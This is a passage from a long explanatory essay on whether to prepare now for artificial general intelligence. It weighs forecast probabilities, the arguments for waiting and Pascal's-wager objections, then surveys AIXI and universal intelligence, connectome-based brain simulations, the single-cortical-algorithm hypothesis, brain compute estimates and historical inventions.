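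Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, and break those molecules down with enzymes that fit only one of the two forms. The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium would escape many of these defences in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would also struggle to infect it. It could live on nutrients that have no left or right form, and might spread with little to stop it.

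Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade and a large investment. They still recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. In June 2025 researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris to discuss the risks, and the same year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Scientists still disagree about which earlier steps to restrict. For example, a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could help chemists make long-lasting drugs, but it would also remove an obstacle to making a mirror cell.

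These biologists treated a danger at least ten years away as a present concern, and by the test above they had good reason to. The chance of a mirror cell arriving within the lead time may be small, but stopping now would sacrifice little, because few laboratories were working towards one and chemists can make most of the useful mirror molecules without it. The scientists could also describe the organism they feared and explain how it would do harm.

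Stopping work on AGI would cost far more than stopping work on mirror bacteria, because large companies have staked their futures on AGI, and people disagree much more about how it would do harm. Someone can therefore consistently support the ban on mirror bacteria and oppose a ban on AGI research. But that person can't dismiss AGI merely because nobody knows how to build it yet, since nobody knows how to build a mirror bacterium either.

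### Whether a 1% chance is enough

In January 2026, the philosopher Richard Chappell tried to make the case for present concern with as few assumptions as possible in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. He thinks superintelligence is only a matter of time. He argues that reasonable uncertainty requires at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long. In his view, a 1% chance of developing a technology within a decade that we might not survive is easily enough to justify urgent investigation and precautions.

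Readers debated this on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people seeking the most effective ways to do good. An AI researcher who posts as fergusq replied that the chance of AGI in any single decade is far below 1% without evidence to raise it, and that there is little or no such evidence. He thought language models lacked abilities AGI would need, such as recognising what they can't do and learning it efficiently, so he didn't consider progress in them to be progress towards AGI.

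Chappell answered that this isn't a typical decade, because superintelligence is more likely to arrive when AI has just surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think it could be close. In reply, fergusq pointed to the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace was writing programs for Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine and the field seemed to be moving very fast. The first general-purpose electronic computer appeared about a hundred years later. Chappell said that Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle and still have given rapid progress a 1% chance.

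The estimate by fergusq is more extreme than it may seem. In the simple model that counts each year since 1956 as a trial, a 0.1% chance of AGI in the next ten years requires a first-trial probability of about 1/10,000. In 1956, a forecaster using that probability would have given the first century of AI research about a 1% chance of producing AGI. She might have good reasons for that, but the fact that most decades don't produce AGI isn't enough to justify it. Another commenter, David Mathers, started from a 25% chance over the next hundred years, or 2.5% a decade if spread evenly. He cut that by a factor of five to be cautious and thought the remaining 0.5% was still worth worrying about.

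Yarrow Bouchard, who also writes on the forum, objected that nobody can prove such estimates wrong. If the next decade passes without AGI, the person who said 2% and the person who said 0.002% can both feel they were right. This is a good reason not to trust anyone's exact figure. But a government deciding whether to fund research still has to act on some figure, and refusing to choose one usually means acting as if the chance were zero.

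Chappell's argument has a larger gap, because 1% isn't enough by itself. Replacing the 4% in the worked example with 1% gives 800,000 lives, but only if early work can remove a tenth of the danger. But fergusq argued that nobody can research a technology that doesn't exist, and that most AI safety research therefore has no measurable effect on the risk. He added that companies, universities and governments already take the risk seriously. That matters because the test should count only the share of the danger that new work would prevent beyond what existing work will. An extra researcher probably adds less to a crowded field than to an empty one.

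Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about AI safety research to comment. Part of his conclusion still holds, because he asked for investigation as well as precautions, and investigation is how people would find out whether precautions can work. Mathers thought society should spend something on the risk of AGI within ten years, but was unsure whether effective altruists should, because they are looking for the single best use of their money.

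### When nobody knows the lead time

The test above assumed a lead time of ten years. A simple rule would then be to start preparing when the time left before AGI equals the time needed to prepare. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticized this rule in October 2025 in a discussion of *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (Bouchard, 2025), which put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Byrnes thought many readers would conclude that there was no hurry to prepare. He called the rule "a terrible model" because nobody knows either length of time or will know it until it is too late. He said it makes no sense to wait, since there is plenty of useful work to do now.

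Bouchard replied that the post was only about whether AGI would come by 2032, and that how far ahead to prepare is a separate question. Someone could consistently argue for starting now even if AGI were 50 or 100 years away. That is correct, so a low chance of AGI by 2032 is not enough on its own to justify waiting.

A forecaster who doesn't know the lead time can still use the test by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks preparation is equally likely to take 5, 15 or 30 years, and gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving within 5 years, 10% within 15, and 30% within 30. Her chance that it arrives within the lead time is the average of the three, 14%. Using only the middle lead time would have given her 10%, so in this example, not knowing how long preparation takes strengthens the case for starting.

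Byrnes doubts that she would have enough time if she waited for clear signs of AGI before starting. He thinks AGI will come from an approach now known only from obscure papers, not from language models. He guesses that no more than two years would pass between that approach's first impressive results and superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, sometimes decades, to set up. If both are right, governments that wait for clear signs will act too late.

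But Byrnes's two years are a guess, and he and Bouchard drew opposite lessons from history. Byrnes noted that language models went from an obscure idea in 2018 to systems that could do Olympiad mathematics seven years later. Bouchard noted that deep learning's first great success in recognising images came about four decades after the invention of backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust a neural network's parameters. Both examples come from the same field, so it is hard to see why either should be the standard for what comes next.

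Bouchard also questioned whether there is much useful work to do now. AGI might emerge suddenly from a combination of deep learning and older methods, or it might come slowly through brain emulation, with a mouse brain emulated in about 2065 and a human brain in about 2125. Bouchard doubted that anyone could find a policy that makes sense in both cases and is unlikely to backfire. This is a stronger reason for waiting than a low probability of AGI by 2032, because it would apply even if AGI were close.

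### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that most work on the dangers of AI is premature. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017) he gave the usual reasons for leaving a distant problem until later: people will then understand it better and have more resources to spend on it. Money can also be invested in the meantime, and a million dollars at 5% a year becomes about seven million after 40 years.

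Early precautions can also target the wrong thing. In 1936 Szilard assigned his chain reaction patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, though most of the patent described a device that could not work. By December 1938 he had given up on the idea and written to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, and within weeks he heard about fission. The secrecy had protected almost nothing, and although it had also cost almost nothing, a large research programme built on the same mistake would have been expensive.

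Hanson made an exception for "foom", the scenario that gave his essay its title, in which one AI system suddenly goes from unimpressive to more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He accepted that if foom were likely, it would justify early work, because nobody would get a chance to respond later. But he thought it very unlikely, and expected AI to improve gradually in many places at once, as most technologies have. He and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about how much warning there will be.

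Suppose the 4% chance of AGI within ten years is split evenly between the first five years and the second, and work begun now removes 10% of the danger throughout. People who wait five years remove none of the danger in the first half, so they must remove 20% in the second to do equally well. Waiting is better only if what they learn in those five years more than doubles the effect of their work. That is possible in a young field, but people usually learn about a problem faster when someone is working on it. Starting now also doesn't stop them from changing course later.

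The philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work should come first in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). His main reason for waiting was nearsightedness, meaning that people see a danger less clearly the further away it is, so detailed work on it is more likely to be wasted. But he gave three reasons for doing some other kinds of work early. It is easier to change the direction of a large effort before it has gathered speed. People who first improve their skills and knowledge can use them in everything they do afterwards. And people who recruit others early give the group more time to grow.

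The last of these can make the lead time very long. If a field has 50 researchers and can double in size every three years without losing quality, it will need about 23 years to reach 10,000. Money spent in the final year would not make up for a late start, because new researchers need experienced ones to train them.

Ord therefore advised that work on a distant danger begin with recruiting, training and setting the direction, and that most of the detailed technical work wait until the danger is closer. This answers part of Hanson's objection, because training a researcher is useful even if nobody yet knows what an AGI will look like. But it doesn't justify spending heavily today on safety measures for a particular design.

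### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Another objection is that the test would justify giving in to absurd threats. If a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you give him five dollars, and you think there is one chance in a billion that he can do it, paying him saves 1,000 lives on average. Almost everyone would refuse, and they would be right to. In the 17th century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal used a similar argument, now called Pascal's wager, to recommend belief in God, arguing that an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss, however unlikely the reward is. Critics say that people who worry about AI are making the same kind of argument.

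Bengio replies that the probabilities in dispute aren't tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of human extinction. He admits that such a figure can't settle policy on its own, because it only summarizes people's intuitions. But even if the survey figure was ten times too high, 0.5% would still be far higher than the stranger's one in a billion.

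This reply is right about the danger, but the decision also depends on the chance that the work makes a difference. In the worked example, that chance is one in 2,500. An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is about one in 8,000, and people wear seat belts because of it. So 10,000 people working on AI safety together wouldn't be making Pascal's wager. Each of them would have on average only one chance in 25 million of being the person whose work saved the world, but the individual's chance is also small in many other joint efforts, such as elections, where a single voter hardly ever decides the result and few people compare voting to Pascal's wager.

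The objection is stronger against someone who also counts future generations. If she counts a trillion people who might live later, even a programme with one chance in a billion of saving them is worth 1,000 lives, and she faces the same problem as she did with the stranger. She could refuse to act on probabilities below some limit, though any exact limit would be arbitrary. She could also count only the eight billion people alive today. A one in a billion chance of saving everyone is then worth eight lives, and she can turn down the programme if it costs too much.

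## What mathematics and brain science specify about general intelligence

How much early work on AGI could achieve depends partly on what people already know about its design. Mathematicians have produced an exact definition of general intelligence and a formula for a perfect agent. Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron in a few small animals, and some think a single learning method explains most of what the human cortex does. Nobody can build an AGI from any of this, for reasons that differ in each case.

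### A score for any agent

The best-known exact definition of intelligence comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions and reduced them to one, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions.

In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent does best by always guessing one head. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal, so it has to work out both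 from the rewards.

The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
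- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent collects in μ on average.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight. Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with a 3-bit program and a complex one with a 10-bit program. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that gets 0.5 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.063, over sixty times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

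They needed a weighting like this because giving infinitely many environments the same weight would not produce a finite total. They favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence.

### The perfect agent

Hutter had already worked out in 2000 which agent would get the highest possible score. He called it AIXI. At step t it takes the action

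aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] × Σ(p) 2^(−l(p)).

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what varies. The formula is easier to read from the right:

- p is a program, and l(p) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every program that, when a universal computer U runs it on the actions a₁…aₘ, outputs exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ.
- e is a percept, an observation together with a reward r. The percepts before step t are the ones AIXI has really received, so programs that contradict its experience drop out.
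- m is the last step that AIXI cares about, and rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until then.
- Each Σ over percepts averages over what the world might do next, and each max assumes that AIXI will choose the best action when that step comes.
- "Arg max" picks the action that begins the best plan.

Suppose, for example, that AIXI has seen the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and must predict the next one. One program doubles the position in the list and gives 10. Another computes 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 for position k, which also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but then 58. Legg and Hutter use this pair to show why IQ tests count 10 as the right answer. If these were the only two programs that fit, and they were 10 and 13 bits long, the doubling program would have eight times the weight of the other, so AIXI would give the doubling program a probability of 8/9.

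If both answers would earn the same reward when correct, AIXI answers 10. But if a correct 10 earns 0.1 and a correct 58 earns 1, the average reward is about 0.09 for answering 10 and 0.11 for answering 58, so AIXI answers 58. It keeps every theory that fits the numbers so far, not just the simplest, and weighs the reward each answer would earn under each theory. If the next number turns out to be 10, AIXI drops the polynomial from the sum.

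AIXI gets the highest average reward over all computable environments, weighted in this way, but other agents can beat it in particular ones. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes, but this time the man shoots him. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter think the sensible player is still more intelligent.

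### Why nobody can run it

Computing AIXI's choices requires determining which of infinitely many programs would produce the right output. Some programs run for a very long time without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether such a program will ever print something, which is the halting problem again. A computer could run more programs for longer, and its total over the matching programs would rise towards the true value, but there would be no way to tell how close it was.

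Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and gives each at most t steps per decision. A computer can run this version, but the time for each decision grows in proportion to t × 2^l. If l is 300 bits, about the length of 38 typed characters, there are roughly 2 × 10^90 programs to try. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^72 seconds to choose its first action, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Almost all useful programs are longer than 38 characters, and each extra character makes the search 256 times as long.

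In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a cleverer approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man, but it was nowhere near a general intelligence. Turning the definition into a practical test is also hard because, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can only approach the true score in the limit.

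### An agent outside its own world

AIXI has another defect, which a faster computer wouldn't fix. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think she is inside the game. AIXI's theories describe how the world responds to its actions, but none describes a world in which an event changes the way AIXI chooses them. A real machine runs on hardware that somebody can reprogram, unplug or damage, and a robot that reasoned like AIXI could not represent the possibility that prying open its own case would alter its thinking.

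This happens because AIXI considers only worlds that a program can generate, or at least approximate in a particular way, and no program can do this for AIXI itself. AIXI therefore can't consider a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a world with two AIXIs. If they played poker against each other, neither could consider the true theory of its opponent.

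The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter proved that certain sequences of actions would prevent such an agent from learning a very simple world, in which each percept repeats the action before it, though the agent might never produce those sequences. They also proved that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic world.

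Another repair gives the agent and its world access to the same imaginary device, a "reflective oracle", which can answer questions about programs that use the device. This lets the agent include itself in its theories of the world. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still assumes unlimited computation. Mathematicians have therefore made progress on how an ideal agent could think about itself, but not on how a real machine could do so with limited computing.

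### Simple by whose standard

The definition also depends on what counts as simple, since the length of a program varies with the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter answer that switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other, and they expect this number to be small for any reasonable computer. But a universal computer could have a one-bit instruction for the polynomial above, and on that computer 58 would be the simple answer. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, concede in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, that the choice of computer may matter in practice.

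*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence by how well an agent decides in many environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. Although the razor is useful in science, nothing guarantees that a world deserves exactly twice the weight of one that is one bit more complex.

Legg and Hutter also admit that a human might not score very highly. Much of the human brain is specialised for human eyes, ears and hands, and most of the environments in the sum contain nothing like what those organs deal with. Legg and Hutter wonder whether some existing learning programs would score higher than people. If so, the score measures something different from the ability to do a capable person's intellectual work, and a machine could be an AGI without scoring well.

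### What a formula without a machine is worth

Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't specify how to build a modern engine. An engineer can use thermodynamics to calculate that an engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 40% of its heat into work, but not to work out where to put the valves.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has not been the main source of recent progress in AI, but they think it gives some reason to expect current methods to go a long way. With logarithms to base 2, a language model's training penalty, −log p, is the number of bits needed to record a token using the model's probabilities, so a token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Training that lowers the penalty therefore finds a shorter description of the text, and AIXI also favours short descriptions. If developers add planning to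 a good enough predictor, the result has roughly the same parts as AIXI. They call this argument neither complete nor conclusive. Its weak point is that it leaves open how much computing and data a useful approximation takes, which could be a little more than companies have now or vastly more than they ever will.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence has flaws, but it is exact. People have had it for almost twenty years and still can't build AIXI, the agent it ranks highest. Perfect chess is also easy to specify but far beyond any real computer. This undermines the common claim that nobody can build an AGI because nobody can define intelligence.

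AIXI's formula is short because it assumes unlimited computation. An agent that can try every program doesn't need good guesses, useful memories or a sense of what to ignore. A brain runs on 20 watts, and the formula leaves out whatever lets it think well within that limit. Since an AGI would also have to run on a real computer, what the formula leaves out may be most of what its builders need to know.

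### Deutsch's objection

David Deutsch thinks it is a mistake to specify intelligence by its outputs. In his 2012 essay arguing that AGI must be possible, he wrote that a customer can specify a temperature converter by listing inputs and the correct outputs. This method fails, he argued, for a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together. If the customer lists the explanations she would accept, she has already created them herself, and a program that prints one creates nothing.

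This rules out any specification that consists of right answers, but not Legg and Hutter's, in which an environment can reward any answer that passes a check. People can often check answers that they could not have found. A proof checker, for example, accepts every valid proof, including proofs nobody has thought of. An explanation of dark matter would have to survive experiments and criticism from physicists. That check is slower and less reliable, but it doesn't require anyone to know the answer beforehand either.

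Deutsch's objection about goals is harder to answer. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment provides the rewards that the agent tries to collect. In remarks reported by The Decoder, Deutsch says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", rather than turning them into actions as a language model turns a prompt into text. A scientist notices a problem that nobody has set her, guesses at explanations, and criticises and tests them. He concludes that people can't test for AGI as they test software. In his view, we know that other people are general intelligences from their stories, which include what they chose to care about.

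Legg and Hutter grant that an agent without a goal could be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they point out that nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. An agent that seeks reward over a long period has to find smaller problems for itself. AIXI, for example, will explore when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later. AIXI's final aim never changes, but Deutsch thinks people can change theirs. People's changing aims might, however, all serve a few fixed drives, such as curiosity and the wish for approval. Nobody has shown which view is right.

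The test that Deutsch and Sam Altman agreed on in September 2025 fits this view, since a machine would have to solve quantum gravity and also explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. The explanation matters because developers could have chosen the problem themselves and rewarded the machine through millions of attempts. AI has already done something like the solving part in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that a model generated in one batch. But mathematicians had posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before any machine worked on it.

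The explanation would be harder to judge, since a language model can write a plausible account of why it chose a problem whether or not the account is true. Judges would need some evidence of how the machine made the choice. A sincere but false account would not prove that the machine lacked intelligence, because psychologists have found since the 1970s that people often give wrong reasons for their own choices too.

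Deutsch's standard is also stricter than the definition of AGI used here. A machine that could solve nearly any problem people gave it, but never chose one itself, could do most of the intellectual work a capable human can. It could also be very dangerous if the people choosing its problems meant harm.

### Maps of nervous systems

Deutsch wants a theory of how people create explanations, and the brain is the obvious place to look for one. Neuroscientists have started by mapping which neurons connect to which others. To make such a map, called a connectome, researchers preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes.

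*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the existing maps. The larger fly map has since appeared in the journal *Cell*, according to the Chinese science news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* gives that map's exact size.

| Animal | What the map covers | Neurons |
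|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | The whole nervous system, first in 1986 | About 300 |
| Female fruit fly | The whole brain | 139,255 |
| Male fruit fly | The brain and the nerve cord, which works like a spinal cord | 166,691 |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 120,000, of which people have checked only a few |
| Human | A cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | About 16,000, of which people have fully checked 104 |

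Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) published the mouse map as *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The map is unusual because the researchers also recorded more than 70,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched videos. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* uses these recordings to train an artificial network that predicts how the neurons respond to kinds of images it was not trained on. The network predicts the responses of part of the visual cortex well, but because it is itself a trained network, its makers still lack a description of how the cortex produces them.

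Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. The images would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

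A finished map would still leave out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how readily each neuron fires. Most maps also omit the chemicals that neurons release to change how whole groups of other neurons respond. In the worm, researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often took routes that researchers would not have predicted from the wiring, because some signals travelled outside the synapses. A map also records a dead animal's brain at a single moment, so it doesn't show how connections change as an animal learns.

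### Simulated worms and flies

The worm is the best test of what a wiring map makes possible, because researchers have had its map for forty years. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, simulates the worm's neurons, muscles and body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated worm can crawl in a basic way but cannot yet find food by smell, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do. A newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag path and some simple sensing. Researchers have also trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and these networks predict the neurons' activity for about 20 seconds. No one has yet recorded 90% of the worm's neurons at once, so modellers must guess many of the numbers they need.

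Simulations of the fly brain have worked better than this record would suggest. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole brain of a female fly with a very crude model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, found by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly feed. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that models of this kind correctly predict which circuits control feeding and grooming. So a fly's wiring alone determines a surprising amount, perhaps because flies are born with most of their behaviour in place.

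In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected a model of a fly brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model was based on Shiu's paper, and Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. After the male map came out, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most didn't run a full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of one, in which a fly played a rhythm game, said the fly had learned a single track and could not play others.

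Convincing behaviour is weak evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. In a deliberately absurd experiment, University of Washington researchers connected a worm's wiring to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements (*The digital sphinx*, Tuthill, 2026). The result walked very much like a fly, but a worm has no legs, so the walking had to come from the training.

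A better check is whether the simulated neurons behave like real ones. In November 2026, researchers from the Janelia campus in Virginia presented a fly model with 96 leg muscles, each connected to the neurons that control it. Xu reports that when the researchers prompted the model to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands down from the brain showed patterns like those in living flies. When the researchers activated these neurons while the model walked forward, it turned. This is progress towards copying a fly, but a perfect copy would have a fly's intelligence, and nobody knows which features of a fly's brain, if any, a human brain uses to do mathematics.

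### One learning method for the whole cortex

Some researchers hope to skip most of this detail. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick, and people need it for language, planning and deliberate thought. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it works in basically the same way. On this hypothesis, one patch handles vision and another speech mainly because they receive different signals, and both learn from those signals by the same method.

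Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who expects AGI to come from an obscure approach, thinks this method may be the key to it. So does Dileep George, a neuroscientist and AI researcher who co-founded two companies that tried to build AI on ideas from the cortex before he joined DeepMind in 2022. If they are right, a programmer needs one learning method and enough computing to run it at scale, rather than separate designs for seeing, speaking and planning. George compares language models to airships, which led aviation in the early 1900s, and his own kind of research to the Wrights' aeroplane, which was worse at first but later overtook airships.

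There is good evidence that the cortex is flexible. Most areas of it have six layers, made up of similar types of cells. In experiments published in 2000, researchers rerouted the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and the ferrets could use it to see. In people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille. The genome also has little room for a separate design for each area of the cortex. It holds about 750 megabytes (3 billion letters at 2 bits each), far too little to specify each of the brain's hundred trillion or more connections.

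But the patches of cortex are not identical. In monkeys and people, the main visual area has roughly twice as many neurons under each square millimetre of surface as most other areas. The motor cortex has hardly any of the fourth layer, which receives most of the incoming signals elsewhere. The rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, so the auditory cortex was apparently not as good at processing vision. In 2014 the psychologist Gary Marcus and two colleagues argued in *Science* that the cortex might use many different elementary operations, wired together in different ways, instead of repeating one. The small size of the genome doesn't settle this, because 750 megabytes can hold many learning methods.

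The cortex also doesn't work alone. It contains only about a fifth of the brain's neurons. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from a patient known as H.M. Most of his cortex was intact, but afterwards he could form almost no new memories of events. Byrnes himself thinks that drives such as curiosity come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that a machine without drives would never learn much. Every mammal has a cortex, so mice presumably share its learning method, if it has one. Since mice can't do physics, either the method needs a very large cortex or people have something else as well.

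The hypothesis is therefore a sensible research plan but not yet a design. Its supporters can say roughly that the method learns to predict what will happen and uses the predictions to plan, but they can't describe it in enough detail for a programmer to reproduce what the cortex does.

### The brain's computing power

People sometimes estimate when AGI will arrive by asking when computers will match the brain's computing power. Joe Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, and Davidson used the report's central figure in his forecasts. One of Carlsmith's methods starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, it must do 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

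The top of this range is ten thousand times the bottom because it is uncertain how many signals the brain handles (a factor of 100) and how much of the detail in a synapse matters for thinking (another factor of 100). Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, and put the chance that it would take more than 10^21 at under 10%. A single advanced AI chip now does about 10^15 simple operations a second. By his central estimate, a laboratory with thousands of such chips has had more than enough raw computing power for years.

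Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the computer has the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second can do them for any program, including one that only adds 1 to a number forever. His figure puts an upper limit on the hardware the right program would need, but it doesn't help identify that program. At most, it implies that slow computers alone don't explain why a laboratory with enough chips hasn't built an AGI.

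Imitating a brain takes memory and fast connections between chips as well as processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10^14 operations a second, which one chip can manage, but also one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the chip holds. They say memory and connection speed now limit such simulations more than processing power does. Researchers with large clusters have nevertheless run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though none of these can hold a conversation or add two numbers. The researchers used simplified neurons and had to guess most of the wiring, since nobody has a map of it.

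## Building a general intelligence without understanding it

Engineers can sometimes build what they can't specify. Developers train language models, for example, without writing out how the models work. So although nobody has a usable design for AGI, that alone doesn't show it must be far off. Many people conclude that it does, and Floridi reasoned this way in 2015 when he called true AI utterly implausible. Some inventions did have to wait for a theory, however, and AGI could be one of them.

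### Engines, maize and bombs

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built a steam engine that pumped water out of a coal mine. James Watt made it far more efficient in the 1760s by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder stayed hot. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and physicists put it into its modern form around 1850. Without that theory, engine builders worked for more than a century by trying changes and measuring how much water an engine raised for each bushel of coal. They had some science to draw on, since 17th-century experimenters had discovered how hard the air pushes on a vacuum, and Newcomen's engine ran on that push.

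Breeders knew even less. About 9,000 years ago, farmers in Mexico began turning teosinte, a wild grass with a few hard seeds on each ear, into maize by saving seed from the plants they liked best. Gregor Mendel did not publish his laws of heredity until 1866, and nobody knew the structure of DNA until 1953. A breeder needs only parents that vary, offspring that resemble them, and a way to tell which are better.

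Nobody could have developed an atomic bomb by gradual trial and error, as breeders develop new varieties of animals, because below a certain mass of uranium the chain reaction dies out and there is no small explosion to learn from. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had to calculate how much of the rare isotope uranium-235 a bomb would need when nobody had separated more than a trace of it. Their answer, about a pound, was far too low, but it helped persuade the British government that a bomb was practical. The United States then spent over a billion dollars on factories for uranium-235 and plutonium before anyone had seen a nuclear explosion.

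The transistor also depended on theory. William Shockley's first design for a semiconductor amplifier failed at Bell Labs in 1945. His colleague John Bardeen used quantum theory to work out that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the electric field. Bardeen and Walter Brattain were studying those surfaces when they built a working transistor in December 1947. Yet for decades radio operators had used crystal detectors made of similar materials without knowing why they worked.

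Trial and error works when people can see a partial success and build on it. Someone can alter an engine that pumps a little water until it pumps more, even without knowing why the changes help. Theory becomes essential when an attempt fails completely unless every part is right, or when each attempt costs too much to repeat.

So far, language models have developed by trial and error, much as steam engines did. Developers make small changes, measure the results and keep what helps. But AGI might need some ingredient that brings no benefit until it is complete, and trial and error would be a poor way to find it. To judge whether small steps can lead to AGI, people often look at evolution, the only process known to have produced general intelligence.

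### Evolution as an engineer

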